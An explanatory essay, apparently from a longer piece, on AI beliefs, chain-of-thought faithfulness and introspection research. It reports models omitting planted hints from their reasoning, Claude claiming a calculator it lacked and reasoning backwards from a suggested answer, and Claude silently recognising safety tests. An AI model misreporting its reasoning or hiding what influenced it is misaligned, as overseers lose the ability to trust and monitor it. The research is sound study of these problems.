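Some of the questions pose the same decision in different terms. In one, the rule is to test the patient if the probability of disease is above one third. In another, missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one. The last is a bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one point if not. A consistent decision-maker should say "yes" to all three when z is above one third.

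For the most capable models, the value of z inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well. These predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra used nearly the same threshold however the researchers described the decision. Weaker models were less predictable, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

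These results make the word "belief" useful for predicting what strong models will do, at least in decisions like these. But consistency is a fairly easy standard to meet. A hospital's risk calculator with a few lines of code for the three kinds of decision would be consistent, and so would Block's machine if its programmers had been careful. An interpretationist can accept that these have beliefs, but then attributing a belief to a model gives no information about how it works. Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

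The example of Ed's keys also shows how much the result of such a test depends on its details. Because α_j can differ between questions, the method could attribute the effect of the word "thinks" to a different threshold for the same belief, and still count the model as coherent. We would find the problem only by comparing the thresholds. If a person told us that Ed thinks the keys are in the hall and then that he goes to the study to get them, we would ask what they meant.

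Beckmann and Queloz require the right mechanism as well as the right behaviour. On their account, an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing, in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. They distinguish between having a concept, knowing a particular fact and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. A model that grasped the principle behind false-belief stories would use one compact mechanism to predict what people will do from what they have seen, instead of a separate association for each kind of story. Small networks sometimes change in this way during training, an effect called grokking. After memorising examples for a long time, they suddenly succeed on new ones and become simpler inside.

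On this view, whether language models understand other people is too general a question. Researchers have to ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, and there may be several at once. OLMo 2's answers fit this view, since they depend on both what Ed saw and the verb.

Buckner doubts that either good behaviour or a mechanism inside the network would make a pure language model a thinker, because it lacks most of what a thinker needs, including lasting memories of its own, stable goals, an imagination and emotions. If a user insults a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of it remains. Users can also get it to switch back and forth between contradictory opinions. Buckner's objection doesn't rely on the slogan that a model is "just a next-token predictor", which Hussain and colleagues answer by pointing out that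 evolution would make people "just next-child producers" by the same reasoning.

Buckner directs this at models such as GPT-3 and BERT, and grants that it may not fit later systems. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study contradicted themselves much less, though nobody tried to talk them out of their answers. Another of the study's findings gives Buckner some support. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and then asked each for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. So part of what one might call the model's belief about a patient formed during the conversation and would have been different in another.

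### Forty-five thousand explanations

If belief depends on mechanism, showing that a model has beliefs requires identifying the mechanism, and internal evidence can leave many candidates. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the tiny XOR network they studied, where a circuit is a subnetwork that gives all the right answers on its own. Each circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Their causal test, which looked for places where the network carries out one of two XOR algorithms, found another 159 explanations.

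These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the researchers count the same algorithm as two explanations when it appears in two places. But the problem grew with network size. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

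However, when the researchers trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, fewer explanations fitted, at least up to four functions. Perhaps a network that computes more functions has less room for redundant parts. Language models perform many tasks with the same parameters, so they might allow fewer explanations than the toy networks suggest. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to demonstrate it.

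The think vector's effect also has two possible explanations. The vector might weaken the model's record of what Ed saw, or it might leave that record unchanged and only make the old place more probable at the end. Both could produce the same changes in accuracy. To tell them apart, researchers would need to find the record and check whether adding the vector changes it.

### Designing a better test

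A behavioural test is most informative when the competing explanations predict different answers. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can match people well on average but fail in exactly the conditions that psychologists included to decide between theories. OLMo 2 13B's separate scores on Ed's four conditions are much more informative than its overall accuracy of 64%, which might be interpreted as a weak theory of mind.

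Changing one thing at a time also lets researchers predict errors. If "thinks" makes the model favour the old place because writers use the word for mistaken beliefs, then "believes" and "assumes" should have much the same effect, while "knows" should make it favour the new place. If the form of the sentence is responsible, all four verbs should have similar effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest trying more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume", but "knows" would best distinguish the two explanations. Predicting a strange error and then finding it supports an explanation more than another correct answer does, because many explanations are consistent with a correct answer. Errors that people also make are less useful, because a model may have learned them from text or, like Centaur, from records of people's choices.

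New items must differ from the classic story in more than names and objects, because a model that has learned the story's pattern can apply it to Ed as easily as to Maxi. A stricter test would vary why Ed doesn't know something. He might be asleep, read an old message, or hear a lie. The rule based on "doesn't see" would then fail, while a model that works out what Ed knows should still succeed. Shah and colleagues also recommend comparing models that differ in size or training, because success in a single model shows only that such a system can do the task, not which of its features are necessary.

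Finally, researchers can check the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues could do this for OLMo 2 because its developers publish the data. They found seven links to the archive that holds the test stories, but the web crawler had saved those pages without the stories. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised Ed's case, though it had probably seen many similar stories. The researchers also propose training a model on text from which all classic false-belief stories have been removed. If its answers still depended on what Ed saw, it could not have learned this from those stories. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, and asking a model whether it has seen a story is no substitute for searching.

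## Can a model's own words tell us how it reached an answer?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the researchers had also traced the calculation through the model's activations and found that the model had used a different method.

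Claude used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, with patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a pattern for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, looking up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Claude uses the same last-digit pattern in other texts, such as when predicting the year of a journal's 36th volume. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if Claude relies on the pattern.

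Llama uses circles to add, and other models also add in unusual ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. They propose that the models add by rotating along it, as in the clock method.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

A model learns to add and to explain addition from different pieces of text. Training on sums in tables and exercises rewards it for predicting the right digits, by whatever mechanism. Training on textbooks and homework forums rewards it for predicting what people write about addition, which is usually that they carried the 1. This training scores the model's explanation on how well it matches a person's, without checking it against the model's own mechanism. Human graders in post-training can't see the mechanism either, so they are likely to reward an explanation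 that sounds right.

We should therefore expect a model to say it adds the way schoolbooks teach, whether or not it does. Small transformers trained only on addition can learn to carry digits, so this account could be true of some models. But a model that doesn't carry digits would probably give much the same account, just as a model that doesn't track beliefs would probably give much the same answer to a well-known false-belief story. The account is thus weak evidence of how the model adds.

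People also give plausible but wrong accounts of their own thinking. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites psychological experiments in which people failed to notice that the experimenter had swapped the outcome of their choice. But researchers can set a particular representation in a language model and then ask the model about it, which they can't do with a person's brain.

### Planted hints

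Unlike Claude's account of how it does addition, a reasoning model's chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the mechanisms the model actually uses.

These mechanisms are hard to observe, so researchers introduce a known cause. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

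Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers the hint changed

According to Young, the rate of mentioning the hint was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought is complete. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often to gain reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

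Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Low rates are therefore not inevitable in reasoning models. The numbers are rough, though, because three methods of judging the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

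Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer may miss a lot. Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it goes beyond the evidence. A keyword may only show that the model repeated the hint, and a model has little reason to discuss a hint in its final answer to a multiple-choice question.

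The test also checks for only one omission, so a model can pass by mentioning the hint and still invent the rest of its reasoning. Other tests compare a model's answers to contradictory questions. For example, a model may answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, giving a sensible-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what settled the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to produce long chains of thought generally do better but are still not entirely faithful.

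### Working backwards from the answer

The Anthropic researchers who studied addition also looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote out its reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64. When another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real computation in that case, but their method might have missed one.

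The researchers then told Claude that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (The actual value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.) When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 4 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning led to the new one.

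The square root and the cosine both read like steps towards an answer. Only the evidence from inside the model shows that it worked backwards from the answer to get one of them. The researchers chose these problems because they had a good idea of what they would find, so the examples don't tell us how often this happens.

### Necessary but incomplete

A chain of thought can be necessary for an answer and still leave out what decided it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, but once it has written down an intermediate result, it can read that result when it produces later tokens. The prompt can then affect the answer along two routes:

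prompt → written steps → answer

prompt → answer

A hint can act through the second route without showing up in the steps the model writes. It can also change which steps the model writes, as in the cosine example.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the first route matters. They disabled part of the activations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for silent reasoning. This harmed its answers to school maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Apparently, the model used the written steps to do some of the work it would otherwise have done in its activations.

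How much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies by task. Young cites Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. Young also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that chains of thought can be useful for monitoring even if they are incomplete. This seems right for some purposes. Someone checking whether a model plans to cheat can use text that leaves out many computations, as long as it mentions such plans often enough. Finding no mention of a plan is much weaker evidence than finding one, especially after training of the kind that kept the acknowledgement rate below 2% in Chen and colleagues' study.

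### What would count as introspection?

A model might do better at reporting what is in its activations than at explaining how it reached an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for such a report to show introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the report has to be true.
- Grounding: the report has to depend causally on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did.
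- Internality: this influence has to run inside the model. A model that reads its own earlier text and infers that it is obsessed with cats doesn't qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has to register that it is in the state before or while it reports it.

Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails the first criterion because it is inaccurate. The statement "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate but may fail the second, since a model can learn to say this without examining itself.

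The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If researchers strengthen a model's internal pattern for love and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then output "love" only because that word has become more probable. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unusual thought. To answer "yes", it must do more than output the word the researchers made more probable. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is only indirect.

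### Injecting a thought

Lindsey prompted a Claude model with "Tell me about" and a word, such as "dust". He recorded the model's activations just before it answered and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for dust, much like the think vector. He then added this vector to the activations at one layer during a later conversation, at varying strengths.

The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought in this way and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition prevents the model from getting the answer from its own words.

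Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the regular Claude models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept influenced its words without leading to a correct report. In another, it identified the word "amphitheaters" only after writing it, which fails the test of internality. At high injection strengths, it mistook the injected concept for something real, such as a speck of dust.

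Even successful reports contain details that nobody can check. Claude might describe an injected thought as intense or unnatural, but the experiment supports only the claim that it detected and named something. Success also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested introspection.

Another experiment comes closer to asking someone why they said something. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the bread vector into the activations before that word, Claude tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its answer depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text. The experiment also shows how such a report can be wrong, since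 Claude claimed an intention that Lindsey had put there.

### Could an outsider have given the same report?

Anyone who learned addition at school could have given Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 without access to its activations. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to give a model privileged access. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Introspection* that the report must be causally connected to the internal state it describes and draw on information that outsiders can't get without special access.

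According to *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models can predict their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer can. This is evidence of some kind of privileged access, but a model may not need to examine its internal states to make these predictions. It could start to produce the answer it would give and describe that answer. Similarly, a person can predict whether they will find a word funny by reading it, without knowing why it makes them laugh.

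Song and colleagues explicitly compared a model with an outsider by asking whether a second model could do as well from the same output. Ferrara points out that their test was about a setting used to sample a model's text, not a change to its activations.

Ferrara combined several such controls in a test of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara changed one component of a model during an ordinary test question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Some runs had no change, and others had a random change. The outside observer was a copy of the model that saw only the visible output.

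The score was the probability that a changed run gets a stronger report than an unchanged one, with ties counting as half. A model that always reports a change scores 0.5, and so does a model that never reports one. The models scored 0.5007.

However, the models' internal states did contain information about the change. In the two models tested with a linear probe, the probe told changed runs from unchanged ones with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model fine-tuned to report such changes was almost perfect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a change, which separated the two kinds of run with a score of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the models fail to put their internal state into words. Comparing the models with the observer adds little here, because the models did no better than chance to begin with.

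### From detection to words

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap between the information a model holds internally and what it reports. They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. Because they had fixed the text of that exchange in advance and stopped the injection before asking about the concept, the model could detect it only from traces in its stored activations.

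When asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When given a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, it gave 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also decoded the activations at each layer as if the model had to answer there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in late layers and then fell sharply in the last two or three, so someone reading only the sampled answers would have missed most of this.

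But a better explanation doesn't always make the model's report more accurate. When the model was asked vaguely whether a concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%. The explanatory document reduced Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty. However, the model could often pick the injected concept from a list, though it never identified cats or bread, and uncertainty alone can't explain that success.

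Zou and colleagues identified some of the parts of a model that turn a change made inside it into a report of that change. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Averaged over six kinds of label, three open models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing at random. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials.

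About 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called "gate heads", influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers took the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection but the gate heads' outputs from a run without one, the model reported a position much less often. So a model can have information about where a change occurred and still answer that there was no change.

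The gate heads may only detect that something is unusual, which critics consider too little to count as introspection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Either way, the ability is narrow. The researchers chose the layer and strength at which each model did best, and kept the 300 concepts it located best. Ferrara changed several kinds of component at many depths, which may be why models of similar size did so much worse in that study.

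A model can name an injected concept correctly but misreport where it came from. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with models that also take images. Gemma-3-27B identified 35% of injected concepts when given a blank grey picture, but only 3% when the picture showed an object. Under stronger injections, it often reported the concept as something in the picture.

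### When the question changes the state

People who want to monitor a chatbot's condition may ask it to rate its happiness from 0 to 9. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with probes for four states, including wellbeing and interest, in eight models. The comparison does not address whether a model feels anything. Each probe measured a direction in the activations, such as one that separates cheerful responses from sad ones.

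They read each probe during the model's last response, before asking for a rating, and again when the model was about to output the number. Where a rating was significantly related to its probe, the earlier reading accounted for 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one for 13.6%. Asking for the rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a neutral question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much.

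This undermines the rating as a measure of the model's state before the question. It doesn't show that asking a model how happy it is makes it more or less happy in any useful sense, because any request for a single number may move the activations into a region where the probe's reading means something else.

When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, average ratings changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the models use something along these directions. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Interest ratings, for instance, may partly reflect wellbeing. Grounding is therefore not enough, because a report can depend on the state it describes and depend just as much on other states.

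### What can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which parts of a model's activations it can report at all. Like Murphy and Brostow, they calculated a direction for each word that makes the model more likely to output it, either immediately or later. To do this, they averaged the effect of small changes at layer ℓ over a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later token) / ∂h(ℓ, token)

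The average picks out words the model is ready to use in many contexts, not just those that come next in one text. The researchers can build part of an activation from a few of these word directions, usually at most 25, and they call that part the J-space component.

This component is small but strongly affects what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, changing "soccer" to "rugby" in the J-space made it name rugby. The researchers then split the vectors for many concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, with a change of the same size, did so in 5%.

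The J-space also holds steps that the model never writes down. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude answered 6. Similar swaps on 50 questions of this kind produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space made it name the language as French and changed the famous author it named in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also break lines at the right width without a character count appearing in its J-space. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, the count did appear there, and changing it changed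 the answer.

Information can therefore guide a model's writing without being in the form the model uses for reports, and a question can bring it into that form. A correct answer may then show what information the model has about the text without showing how the model used that information to write.

This may be partly why Claude couldn't explain its addition. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the totals 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its J-space in successively later layers. It might be able to report such totals but not the paths that produced them. This is a guess, because swapping number words in the J-space often failed. The researchers can't tell whether Claude calculates with small numbers elsewhere or whether their method misses part of how it represents them. The method also covers only single-token words, and the researchers call it approximate and incomplete.

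A model also may not report everything it can. In safety tests, the researchers found words such as "fake" in Claude's J-space even when its output didn't mention a test, which suggests that it had recognised the test. And a rich report need not be specifically about the model. Disabling much of the J-space removed most of the language of experience from Claude's descriptions of its own thoughts, but also from its descriptions of how an imagined person feels while waiting by the phone for bad news.

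Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. They claim that the J-space has some of the same functions, but not that the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They questioned Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the study, which changed partly in response.

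### When a self-report is evidence

As with passes on a false-belief test, the strength of a self-report depends on the ratio between how often a model gives it when it is in the state and how often it gives it otherwise. For reports that something has changed in a model's activations, the tests give:

| Test | Reports after a change | Reports without one | A report multiplies the odds of a change by |
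|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 | probably at least 7 |
| Qwen 32B, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 32B, with an explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% | 50 |

(The first multiplier is uncertain because a model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials.)

A denial is much weaker evidence. Opus 4.1 failed to correctly report an injection in about 80% of the trials that had one, so a denial raises the odds that nothing was injected by a factor of at most about 1.25. For the same reason, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is poor evidence that the hint had no effect, at least in models that seldom acknowledge hints.

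These ratios apply only to the model, prompt and kind of state tested. Opus 4.1's success with injected words doesn't show that its explanations of how it adds are reliable. To test such explanations, researchers could train one small model to add by carrying digits and another to add by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. They could then give both models the same written explanations of addition and ask each how it reached 95. If both models described carrying the 1, their explanations would not be evidence of how either had added.
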